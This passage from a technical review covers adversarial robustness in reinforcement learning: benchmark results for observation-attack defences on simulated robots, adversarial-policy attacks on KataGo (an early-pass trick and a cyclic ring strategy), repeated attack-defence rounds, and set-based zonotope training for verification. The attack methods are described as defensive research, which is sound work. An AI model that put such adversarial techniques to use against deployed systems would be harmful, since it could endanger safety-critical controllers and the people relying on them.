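| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
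| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, the two defences with the highest returns without attack, WocaR-RL and SA-ATLA, lost almost all of their return when attacked, while RADIAL lost less than 1%. But RADIAL lost about 75% of its return on Hopper and 83% on Walker2d, so it does not solve the problem. Excluding Advis, the best defence was RADIAL on HalfCheetah, SA-Reg on Hopper and PA-ATLA on Walker2d. RADIAL also had the lowest unattacked return on HalfCheetah. It may have learned a gait that depends little on the sensor readings, which would make false readings nearly harmless.

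These figures are less pessimistic than "lowest return" suggests, because Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean for each attacker, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. This makes the comparison less sensitive to outliers, but it excludes the worst quarter, which would matter most in a safety-critical system.

No single type of attack was enough to find the lowest return in every case. Robust SARSA caused the lowest return in ten of the table's eighteen cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD had the most attackers and Liang and colleagues had called it the strongest existing attack. The clearest example is the PA-ATLA policy for Walker2d, whose return was 4,701 under the strongest of 600 SA-RL attackers, 3,737 under the strongest of 1,296 PA-AD attackers and 1,624 under Robust SARSA. PA-ATLA trains policies against PA-AD attackers, so this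 one may have learned to resist those and similar attacks.

The best settings for an attacker also depend on the defence. Andam and colleagues ran the same 432 PA-AD settings against six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each, about 22 settings. For every pair of lists, the ratio of settings on both to settings on at least one was low. A researcher who tunes an attacker against one defence and reuses it on another will therefore tend to overestimate how robust the second defence is.

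Averages over attackers can mislead in a similar way. In another comparison, of five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks, a few attackers reduced the score of the agent with the best mean and median to almost nothing. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg when Andam and colleagues averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but SA-Reg did better when they included more. That 2% is about 47 of the 2,328 attackers, so a fairly small group caused SA-Reg's poor result in the table. A smaller test could easily miss such a group. If 1% of attackers can break a policy, there is about a 74% chance that 30 attackers drawn at random will all fail, and about an 11% chance that 216 will all fail.

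### How far to trust these scores

Andam and colleagues were testing their own method, Advis, which came first on all three robots. They rewrote all the competing methods for a new software library. They also trained Advis in five parallel copies of the simulator and the other methods in two, which gave Advis larger batches.

The researchers chose each method's training settings using the same attackers that produced the final scores. They discarded agents that performed poorly without attack, tested the rest against 20 random attackers, and picked the best using the full set of attackers. This selection probably makes all six defences look somewhat more robust than they would against fresh attackers. It also makes the collapses more convincing, since even the most robust SA-ATLA agent they could find for HalfCheetah fell to 343.

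The WocaR-RL result needs extra caution. The method has two coefficients, one for the worst-case critic and one for the smoothness penalty, but the list of settings searched includes only one of them. The paper reporting the result also states that the SA-Reg loss was not added to other methods. If WocaR-RL's own version of that loss was left out as well, the defence tested was incomplete.

For SA-Reg and SA-ATLA, we can compare the new scores with those Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, at the same perturbation radii. Zhang and colleagues used hundreds of attackers per agent.

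| Defence and robot | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Andam and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg, HalfCheetah | 3,632 → 3,028 | 4,903 → 3,796 |
| SA-Reg, Hopper | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,555 → 1,129 |
| SA-Reg, Walker2d | 4,487 → 2,908 | 6,129 → 401 |
| SA-ATLA, HalfCheetah | 5,417 → 2,170 | 5,401 → 343 |
| SA-ATLA, Hopper | 2,559 → 976 | 3,261 → 869 |
| SA-ATLA, Walker2d | 3,138 → 2,213 | 6,132 → 222 |

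The Hopper results agree closely, and SA-Reg did better on HalfCheetah in the newer experiments. The other three scores fell by at least 84%. Stronger attackers probably explain part of this, but the policies also differed. The new Walker2d policies scored far higher when not attacked, and a faster walker may be easier to trip. The two teams also used different versions of the simulator. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the one with median robustness.

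The comparison also leaves out the strongest defence from 2021, in which Zhang and colleagues combined alternating training, the SA-Reg penalty, and a policy network with a memory of past readings. On HalfCheetah this combination scored 6,157 without attack and 4,806 under the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues tested each defence separately and without memory, so it is unknown how the combination would do against 2,328 attackers.

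The original WocaR-RL experiments are harder to reconcile with the 2026 ones. Liang and colleagues reported that on Walker2d, WocaR-RL got 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, using about half the training samples. In the 2026 experiments, WocaR-RL got a reward of 185 and PA-ATLA got 1,624.

Andam and colleagues do not report scores for an undefended policy, so readers cannot tell from their results how much any defence helped. In the 2021 experiments, undefended policies' scores fell to 636 on Hopper, 1,086 on Walker2d and −660 on HalfCheetah. Against that rough baseline, SA-Reg, RADIAL and Advis helped a great deal on HalfCheetah, but PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL gave no protection on Hopper.

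### Attack, defend, attack again: the Go experiments

The best evidence on repeated rounds of attack and defence comes from the board game Go, in which a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions per move. The networks discussed here reach superhuman play with a few dozen to a few hundred positions per move.

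In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it had to play legal moves. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

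Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary loses to amateurs, but this "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 72% when it examined ten million.

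Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this attack.

**Training on known losing positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using hand-written positions that contained such rings to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. A year later, the original adversary could no longer win a game. Tseng and colleagues continued training a descendant of that adversary, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions per move. A second adversary, which started from an earlier and weaker version, used a trick unrelated to rings, getting KataGo to give away two stones where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

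The developer added positions from both adversaries to the training data in February 2024. By May, the first adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% and the second's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the May network. It used a larger version of the ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues next automated nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained against when searching 256 positions per move, and it kept beating the older ones. But the final adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo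 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 42% when it searched 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries that had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 positions per move. Both learned new forms of the ring attack.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. The original adversary, without further training, beat the program in 2.5% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the adversary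 won 78% of games even when the program searched 65,536.

The last column of the table shows the adversary's training compute as a share of the defender's. The adversary's compute includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | Positions per move | Adversary's win rate | Share of defender's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022 network) | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
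| Known positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
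| Nine rounds, second new adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure mostly reflects how little training the transformer had received, rather than a successful defence. The transformer was trained for 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo's 2022 network. Training the original adversary had taken about 2,200 GPU-days, and adapting it to the transformer took roughly another 410, less than the transformer's own training.

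### What carries over from Go to control

Go has no perturbation radius. KataGo always sees the true board, and the adversary harms it by making moves that change the game itself, whereas an observation attack changes only what the policy sees. The win rates above do not measure how much return a control policy would lose at ε = 0.1.

The experimental design does carry over, as does the gap it revealed between old and new attackers. Each KataGo network defended well against the adversaries in its training data but lost to a new one, often to a variation that Tseng and colleagues say a human would handle as easily as the original. SA-ATLA has the same structure as the nine rounds, but its rounds are much shorter. The attacker and the policy each get one update before the other's turn, so the policy may never face an attacker that has fully adapted to it. The fall from 5,401 to 343 on HalfCheetah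 came from attackers that had two million steps to adapt to a fixed policy.

Control could be easier or harder to defend than Go. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed favourable to the defender. The program is far stronger than any human, the adversary has a limited choice of legal moves, and playing well against the worst opponent does not conflict with playing well in general. In control, these two goals often do conflict, as the returns without attack in the first table suggest. But a small perturbation radius restricts an attacker much more than the rules of Go do, and control policies are often small enough for a verifier to analyse.

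### What the defences gained

All three Go defences failed by Tseng and colleagues' standards, but two of them made attacks weaker or harder to carry out. No adversary won more than 56% of its games against a KataGo network that had trained on attacks and searched 65,536 positions per move, whereas the original adversary had won 72% against the undefended network searching ten million. The win rates of the two new adversaries in the nine-round experiment fell to 4% and 5% when KataGo increased its search to 4,096 positions per move.

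Later adversaries also needed more compute. In the first round, the adversary used 238 GPU-days before it was training against KataGo at 1,024 positions per move. In the fourth, it used 1,195 GPU-days and did not get past 256 positions per move. The ninth adversary did much better, but its training, including that of all its predecessors, had taken about 7,300 GPU-days, more than three times as much as the original adversary.

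Over nine rounds, KataGo's additional training took 282 GPU-days, while the adversaries' training took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender can therefore remove a known, unchanging attack with relatively little compute. This may be enough for a company that can monitor its system and retrain it after each new attack. It helps an aircraft operator less, because the first successful attack may cause a crash.

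The defence also made the network somewhat weaker. When both programs examined 4,096 positions per move, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the network that had been through all nine rounds.

Tseng and colleagues identify the compute needed to find attacks as the bottleneck, and suggest more efficient attack algorithms that would let a defender train against many more of them. They also mention another group's 2024 hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which resisted the ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable to them.

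In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) address the same bottleneck in control by removing the separate attacker from alternating training. They proved that, for a fixed policy and a softened limit on perturbations, the attacker's value function is the policy's worst-case value function with the sign reversed. The training program can therefore derive the attacker from a critic it already trains, without running extra episodes.

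*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the strength of training attacks to each state. If a robot must cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal and the attacker can completely scramble its readings there, it never gets across and has nothing to learn from. But attacks weak enough for the bridge may be too weak for the robot to learn anything from them elsewhere. Schott and colleagues therefore use a critic to adjust the strength so that the agent can always still obtain a chosen fraction of the reward at stake. In their experiments, the resulting policies withstood a wider range of perturbation sizes than policies trained at a fixed radius.

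Both methods make adversarial training more efficient, and they may well produce policies that are harder to attack. But they still rely on learned critics, which can be wrong, to find or scale the attacks.

### Attacks that fail because the gradient is uninformative

A defence can also stop an attack without making the policy any safer. Suppose the drone's software rounds every altimeter reading to the nearest five centimetres before passing it to the policy. After a tiny change in the reading, the policy's input usually stays the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method therefore leaves the reading unchanged, and the policy appears robust. Yet an error of 0.1 metres still shifts the rounded reading by the same amount, and the drone climbs or descends as it did without the rounding.

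Ordinary training can fool an attack test even when designers don't intend it to. Work from 2026 found that training image classifiers by reinforcement learning can disrupt gradient attacks without removing the adversarial regions, which are the sets of nearby images that the classifier gets wrong.

Robust SARSA and PA-AD both depend on gradients through the policy, so they can fail when those gradients are uninformative. SA-RL avoids this problem because it only observes how the policy acts. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was the strongest attack against SA-ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL. Uninformative gradients could explain this result, but so could SA-RL's planning over whole episodes. The result is still a good reason to include in any test at least one attack that does not use the policy's gradients.

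### What a failed attack is worth

The outcome of training an attacker is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues' original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. In the later experiment, the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly. The ninth adversary beat the same versions of KataGo, which suggests that the earlier adversaries did poorly because they got stuck rather than because KataGo had become robust.

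At 4,096 positions per move, the two new adversaries won 4% and 5% of their games, and further training had stopped helping. The final adversary won 59% against the same network. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the two new adversaries, the results could have misled them in the same way, because the nine-round defence would have looked successful at high search.

More systematic searches reduce this risk. Andam and colleagues tried random samples of up to 56 settings for the Robust SARSA attack on PA-ATLA, and none produced a stronger attacker than their grid had. That is some evidence that the grid was thorough for this type of attack, but it doesn't cover types that nobody has invented yet. SA-Reg's result on BankHeist shows how much a new type can matter.

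A successful attack proves that a policy is vulnerable. Anyone can confirm this for SA-ATLA by replaying the attackers that reduced its return on HalfCheetah to 343. RADIAL's result on the same robot is much weaker evidence, even though it took just as many attackers to produce, because attacks give only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return. RADIAL's worst-case return there could be 4,000 or below zero.

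## How set-based training works

Adversarial training updates a policy using single points from the box of allowed observations. Set-based training passes the whole box through the network, computes an enclosure of all possible outputs, and adjusts the weights to shrink that enclosure. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) introduced the method for image classifiers, and Wendl and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) later applied it to barrier certificates, functions that prove a system never enters an unsafe state.

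### Zonotopes and linear layers

A box contains infinitely many points, so the computation needs a compact way to describe a set. Both methods use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of generator vectors, which form the columns of a matrix G:

⟨c, G⟩ = {c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1}.

Each generator is a direction in which the set extends, and the matching entry of β sets how far a point lies along it. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. The box of allowed observations around a state s is the zonotope ⟨s, εI⟩, where I is the identity matrix. For the quadrotor with ε = 0.1, the generators are (0.1, 0) for the altitude error and (0, 0.1) for the speed error.

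A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. It turns the point c + Gβ into (Wc + b) + (WG)β, so the output set is exactly the zonotope ⟨Wc + b, WG⟩. The first hand-written quadrotor policy, a = −0.02 − 0.5z − 0.3v, is a single linear layer. When the drone hovers at its target, the policy turns the box into a zonotope with centre −0.02 and generators −0.05 and −0.03. The absolute values of the generators add up to 0.08, which is the distance from the centre to either end. The exact range of actions is therefore −0.10 to 0.06.

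### ReLU layers

A ReLU unit can bend the set, and a zonotope cannot represent the bend. If the unit's possible inputs are all positive, it passes the set on unchanged, and if they are all negative, it outputs zero. A zonotope can represent both results exactly. If the possible inputs include both negative and positive values, the method replaces the ReLU with a straight line and adds a band wide enough to cover the difference between the two.

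The line has slope m = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The difference ReLU(y) − m·y is zero at y = 0 and rises to −ul/(u − l) at both ends. The output therefore always has the form

m·y + e + e·β_new, with e = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here β_new is an additional coefficient between −1 and 1, and e is the length of its generator. Singh, Gehr and colleagues proved in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018) that this slope minimizes the area of the enclosure when plotted against the unit's input.

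The new generator causes the excess because it lets the difference between the ReLU and the line vary freely, even though the true difference is determined by y. A unit whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero adds no excess, so a network is easier to enclose tightly when few of its units can switch on or off within the box.

The same construction works for other activation functions. Wendl and colleagues' actors end in a tanh unit, which keeps the action between −1 and 1. For tanh, Koller and colleagues again take the slope of the chord and find the exact error by checking at most four points. They proved that the resulting band never has a larger area than the one Singh and colleagues used.

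### Enclosing the faulty policy

The policy f(x) = −x + 50·ReLU(x − 0.095) from the theory section has a spike in the last half centimetre of the altimeter error, which a gradient attack starting from zero never reaches. Its true outputs on [−0.1, 0.1] run from −0.095 to 0.15. The ReLU's input runs from l = −0.195 to u = 0.005, so the slope is 0.005/0.2 = 0.025 and e is about 0.0024. In the table, β₁ stands for the sensor error and β₂ for the error that the ReLU introduces.

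| Quantity | Centre | Generator for β₁ | Generator for β₂ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| x − 0.095 | −0.095 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.195 to 0.005 |
| ReLU(x − 0.095) | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | −0.005 to 0.005 |
| 50·ReLU(x − 0.095) | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.122 | −0.244 to 0.25 |
| f(x) | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.122 | −0.144 to 0.15 |

The upper end of the enclosure is 0.15, which is the true maximum, but the attack returned only 0.10. Outputs above 0.12 are unsafe, so an attempt to prove this policy safe correctly fails.

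The enclosure is too wide at the lower end, where it extends to −0.144 although the policy never goes below −0.095. If a second rule required every command to stay above −0.12, the policy would obey it, but this enclosure would be too loose to prove that. Splitting the interval at 0.095 and enclosing each part separately would solve this, because the ReLU is off throughout one part and on throughout the other. Many verifiers split problems this way, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Koller and colleagues want to train networks that a verifier can handle without splitting.

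Interval arithmetic, which stores only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, gives a looser upper bound than the zonotope. It adds the range of −x, from −0.1 to 0.1, to the range of the spike, from 0 to 0.25, and gets −0.1 to 0.35. The sum cannot reach 0.35, because −x is largest at one end of the interval and the spike is largest at the other. The zonotope captures this dependence because both terms share the coefficient β₁, so their generators partly cancel (0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025). Interval arithmetic gives a tighter lower bound, though, so neither enclosure contains the other.

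### A gradient for every output

To train on an enclosure, a program needs a loss function that takes a set as its input. For an output zonotope Y = ⟨c, G⟩ and a target t, Koller and colleagues use

(1 − τ)·L(t, c) + (τ/ε)·‖Y‖.

The first term is an ordinary loss L, evaluated at the centre. The second measures the size of the enclosure as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G, divided by the number of outputs. The volume would be a more natural measure, but it takes too long to compute. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

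This loss depends on both c and G, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Koller and colleagues use these gradients, c′ and G′, as the centre and generators of another zonotope, the gradient set. The output c + Gβ then has its own gradient, c′ + G′β. For the size term, G′ is a positive multiple of G, so each output's gradient points directly away from the centre and is larger for outputs farther from it. Training moves outputs against the gradient, so this term pulls every output toward the centre, most strongly the outermost ones. The accuracy term moves the whole set toward the target.

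The program then passes the gradient set backward through the network, one layer at a time. At a ReLU, the calculation takes into account that the slope and the error band depend on l and u. Training can therefore learn to move a unit's range away from zero, which removes its error from the enclosure. At a linear layer whose input set was ⟨c, G⟩, the weights change according to

c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ.

The first product is the update that ordinary training would make for the centre, and the second adds a contribution from each generator. The result is a single matrix, so each weight changes by one definite amount even though the method uses a different gradient for each output.

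For the faulty policy, −w·x + v·ReLU(x − b), the size of the enclosure, measured as half its width, starts at about 0.147. The derivatives of this half-width are about −0.1 for w, 0.005 for v and −49 for b, so a gradient step that reduces it works almost entirely by raising b. With a step size of 0.0001, one update moves b from 0.095 to about 0.0999 and removes nearly the whole spike. Adversarial training on x = −0.1 could not change b.

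Once the spike is gone, the half-width is about 0.1·w, and the penalty starts to reduce w. At w = 0 the enclosure has no width, but the policy ignores the altimeter. The accuracy term has to prevent this, and τ determines how strongly the policy still responds to the altimeter.

### Interval bound propagation, DiffAI and SABR

Earlier methods also trained networks on sets. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) passed intervals through image classifiers. A linear layer maps the centre of the intervals as usual and multiplies their half-widths by the absolute values of the weights, while a ReLU acts on each end separately. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. The network is then trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss for the worst outputs the bounds allow,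 in which the correct class has its lowest score and every other class has its highest. To keep training stable, Gowal and colleagues started with a perturbation radius of zero and raised it gradually.

DiffAI, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) presented in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, can use zonotopes to get tighter bounds. Koller and colleagues point out that it also uses only the worst case for its loss and discards the other information in the set.

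SABR, described in *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), combines an attack with interval bounds. It first runs projected gradient descent to find a harmful point. It then places a small box of radius λε around that point, shifts the box if necessary to keep it within the allowed perturbations, and trains on the worst case in the box. With λ = 1 this is interval bound propagation, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

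Because the box is small, SABR can miss the same failures as the attack, and Müller and colleagues state that SABR generally gives no valid bound for the whole region. On the faulty policy, the attack ends at x = −0.1, so the small box runs from there to −0.1 + 0.2λ. It reaches the spike only if λ is above 0.975. Koller and colleagues used λ values of 0.1 and 0.4 when they ran SABR for comparison.

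Interval bound propagation would also repair the faulty policy. Its upper bound is 0.1·w + v·(0.1 − b), and the quickest way to lower this is again to raise b. The repair comes from covering the whole interval, and that does not require a gradient set. However, the interval bound falls when w falls, because it does not account for the cancellation between the two terms, while the zonotope initially narrows when w rises.

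Set-based training is distinguished by penalising the size of the action set, which avoids having to choose a harmful direction. A classifier has an obvious worst case, a high score for the wrong class, but the harmful direction for a controller changes with the situation. For example, extra thrust is bad for a drone above its target and may help one below it. The disadvantage of penalising size is that it also penalises harmless variation.

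Tighter enclosures do not always give better training. Müller and colleagues report that interval bounds, the loosest common method, had consistently produced better certified results than tighter methods, and they cite other researchers' explanation that tight bounds create harder optimisation problems. Gowal and colleagues found that a network can adapt during training until even interval bounds fit it closely. But Müller and colleagues also attribute excessive regularisation, in which training suppresses the network's response so much that it loses accuracy, to the large errors of interval bounds. In Koller and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, zonotopes did slightly better than intervals, so the advantage of tighter sets may be modest.

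To save computation on images, Koller and colleagues sometimes replaced the full box with a smaller zonotope built from several attacks, with the average attack as its centre and the attack directions as its generators. These zonotopes can miss harmful perturbations for the same reason that SABR's boxes can. The reinforcement learning version uses the full box at every state.

### The reinforcement learning algorithm

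Wendl and colleagues base their algorithm on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the standard actor-critic method used in the training described in the first section.

1. Give the actor π and the critic Q random weights, and create an empty buffer for recorded steps.
2. At each step of an episode, take the current state s and build the observation set S = ⟨s, εI⟩.
3. Pass S through the actor to get an action set A, which encloses every action that an allowed false reading could cause.
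4. Add random noise to the centre of A so that the policy explores. This shifts the set without changing its size.
5. Carry out the action at the centre of A, and receive the reward r and the next state s′.
6. Store the state, the action set, the reward and the next state in the buffer.
7. Draw a batch of 64 stored steps and compute the usual target for each, y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).
8. Update the critic, then the actor, and return to step 2.

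In step 5 the simulator receives only one action, and the sets affect only the weight updates. No false reading influences the flight, so the drone visits the states it would reach with accurate sensors and some exploration noise.

The centre of the action set also differs slightly from the action the policy takes on the true state. In the one-dimensional example, the centre is about 0.003, while f(0) is zero. Wendl and colleagues proved that, at each ReLU, the centre of the enclosure equals the average output if the input is uniformly distributed over its range. The simulated drone therefore roughly follows the policy's average response to noise, although small discrepancies can build up over several layers.

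### Updating the critic

The set-based version of the critic takes the observation set and the action set together and returns an interval of estimated returns, with centre c and width d. Its loss is

½(c − y)² + (η_Q/ε)·ln d.

The first term is the usual squared error and pulls the centre toward the target. The second penalises the width, with a weight η_Q that the designer chooses. Wendl and colleagues used η_Q = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, which makes the coefficient 0.1. Because the penalty is logarithmic, halving the width then lowers the loss by about 0.07 whether the interval is wide or narrow. Correcting an error of 0.37 in the estimated return lowers the loss by the same amount.

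The logarithm comes from a probabilistic derivation. If the critic's output is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of width d, its probability density is 1/d, whose negative logarithm is ln d. Assuming normally distributed errors around the target gives the squared term. The derivation explains the form of the loss but proves nothing about robustness, and an attacker has no reason to choose readings uniformly.

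With the logarithmic penalty, the gradient of ln d shortens every generator by the same amount, so small ones can disappear while large ones lose only a small fraction of their length. The penalty Koller and colleagues used for classifiers instead shortens each generator in proportion to its length.

Another difference is that the ln d penalty falls toward minus infinity as the width approaches zero, so a network that ignored its input would have the best possible score. Gradient descent with moderate penalty weights evidently avoids this useless solution, since the trained policies still fly well without noise, but the objective does not rule it out. Wendl and colleagues found that very large weights slowed or prevented learning.

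### Updating the actor: SA-PC and SA-SC

The actor's update also has a part for the centre and a part for the generators. The centre of the action set moves in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, exactly as in ordinary DDPG. The generators follow

−(η_μ/ε)·[ω·∇ ln d(A) + (1 − ω)·∇ ln d(Q)],

where d(A) is the width of the action set, d(Q) is the width of the critic's output interval, and both gradients are with respect to the generators of the action set. If there are several actions, the first term adds up the logarithms of their widths. The weight η_μ controls how strongly the method favours small sets, and ω, between 0 and 1, controls which set it shrinks.

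With ω = 1, the penalty depends only on the action set, so the critic can be an ordinary one that takes the centre of that set as input. Wendl and colleagues call this variant SA-PC, for "set-based actor, point-based critic". In the SA-SC variant, both networks are set-based, and setting ω = 0 penalises only the spread in estimated return.

Suppose a vehicle has two controls, steering and throttle, and the critic's estimate depends fifty times as strongly on steering. SA-PC shrinks the range of both controls regardless. SA-SC with ω = 0 mainly shrinks the range of steering, because variation in throttle hardly widens the critic's interval. The policy should therefore be able to keep responses that are harmless according to the critic. In Wendl and colleagues' tests, SA-PC did produce the more cautious policies, which tolerated large perturbations best but lost some performance under small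 ones.

However, SA-SC depends on the critic, whose interval is not the range of returns an adversary could cause. The set-based critic pairs each false state ŝ with the action the policy takes there, as though ŝ were the true state. The targets also come from steps in which the sensors were accurate, so the critic does not learn how much a long attack would reduce the return. Training could even narrow the interval by making the critic less sensitive, without improving the policy. When Wendl and colleagues set η_Q to 1, the critic's estimates became too flat and performance under small perturbations got worse.

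SA-PC avoids these problems with the critic's interval, but its penalty covers only one decision at a time. With the published settings (η_μ/ε = 1), the penalty is lower for the weakly damped quadrotor policy from the first section by ln(0.16/0.11), or about 0.37, because that policy's action set is narrower. Yet an adversary can force a larger altitude error on this policy. The centre term may compensate, because weak damping also lowers the return when the sensors are accurate, but the algorithm does not ensure this.

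### Computing cost

A set-based pass takes more computation than an ordinary one because it carries a centre and all the generators through the network instead of a single vector. For a network with κ layers of at most n neurons, Koller and colleagues give a computational complexity of O(n²κ) for ordinary training and O(n²qκ) for set-based training, where q is the number of generators. q can be as large as the number of inputs plus the number of activation units. The quadrotor's actor has two inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and one output, so its action set can have up to 99 generators.

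SA-SC then sends all of these through the critic, which can add another 96. If N_A and N_C are the total numbers of neurons in the actor and the critic, the costs per training sample are

SA-PC: O(n_A²·N_A·κ_A)

SA-SC: O(n_A²·N_A·κ_A + n_C²·(N_A + N_C)·κ_C).

Both have polynomial complexity, and graphics processors handle the additional columns in parallel. On the quadrotor, SA-PC took less than twice as long as ordinary training, and SA-SC took about five times as long. SA-SC also needs more memory because the buffer stores whole action sets.

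The same research group has since removed the factor q by changing the network. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two subnetworks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. An upper bound on the output is the first subnetwork's value at the top corner of the box minus the second's value at the bottom corner, and swapping the corners gives a lower bound. Two ordinary passes are enough to compute both bounds, and training can penalise the distance between the bounds directly.

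This approach can be looser on small networks. The faulty policy is already such a difference, with 50·ReLU(x − 0.095) as the first part and x as the second. This gives bounds of −0.1 and 0.35, the same as intervals give. Fingerhut and colleagues proved that no choice of the two parts can make the enclosure narrower than the function's total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls), which is 0.44 here. The zonotope is only 0.29 wide. But zonotope errors accumulate with depth and the number of inputs, and the new bounds were tighter in their tests on deeper networks. They tested the architecture on regression and on models of dynamical systems, but have not yet used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

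### Why verification must still follow

Training with sets makes a policy easier to verify but does not verify it, which Wendl and colleagues list first among their method's limitations. Each enclosure computed during training is a valid step-wise guarantee, but only for one state and for the current weights, which change at the next update. The penalty encourages small enclosures, but no step of the algorithm checks whether an enclosure is small enough to keep the drone safe.

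Training also computes enclosures only as far as the action, or the critic's estimate of its value. The algorithm never passes an action set through the drone's equations of motion to see where the drone could end up, which verification of the final policy requires. Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states, encloses the possible actions, uses the equations of motion to enclose the states that could follow, adds the sensor error again, and repeats these steps until the end of the episode.

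Any excess in one action set enlarges the next set of states, which widens the observation set at the following step and usually makes more ReLU units add errors. After enough steps, the enclosure can become too large to prove anything, even if the policy is safe. Set-based training makes the policy react less to false readings and reduces the excess in the enclosure of its reactions. Only the reachability computation can establish whether this is enough for a particular policy, perturbation radius and time horizon.

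## Set-based training compared with adversarial-training baselines

Wendl and colleagues compared set-based training with ordinary and adversarial training on four small control tasks, and on a fifth that no current tool can verify. The final version of their paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Their set-based agents had much better proven returns at large perturbation radii. It is hard to tell how much of this lead is real robustness and how much comes from networks that are easier to analyse. Two experiments outside reinforcement learning, on a robot arm and on image classifiers, help to separate these effects.

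### Tasks and training methods

The four tasks with proofs have between two and six state variables.

| Task | State | Actions | Goal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | Altitude, vertical speed | Thrust | Hold a target altitude | 3 s |
| Inverted pendulum | Angle, angular speed | Torque | Stay upright | 3 s |
| Navigation | Position (x, y), heading, speed | Turning, acceleration | Reach the origin without hitting an obstacle | 8 s |
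| 2D quadrotor | Horizontal and vertical position, tilt, and the speed of each | Two propellers | Hold a target position | 3 s |

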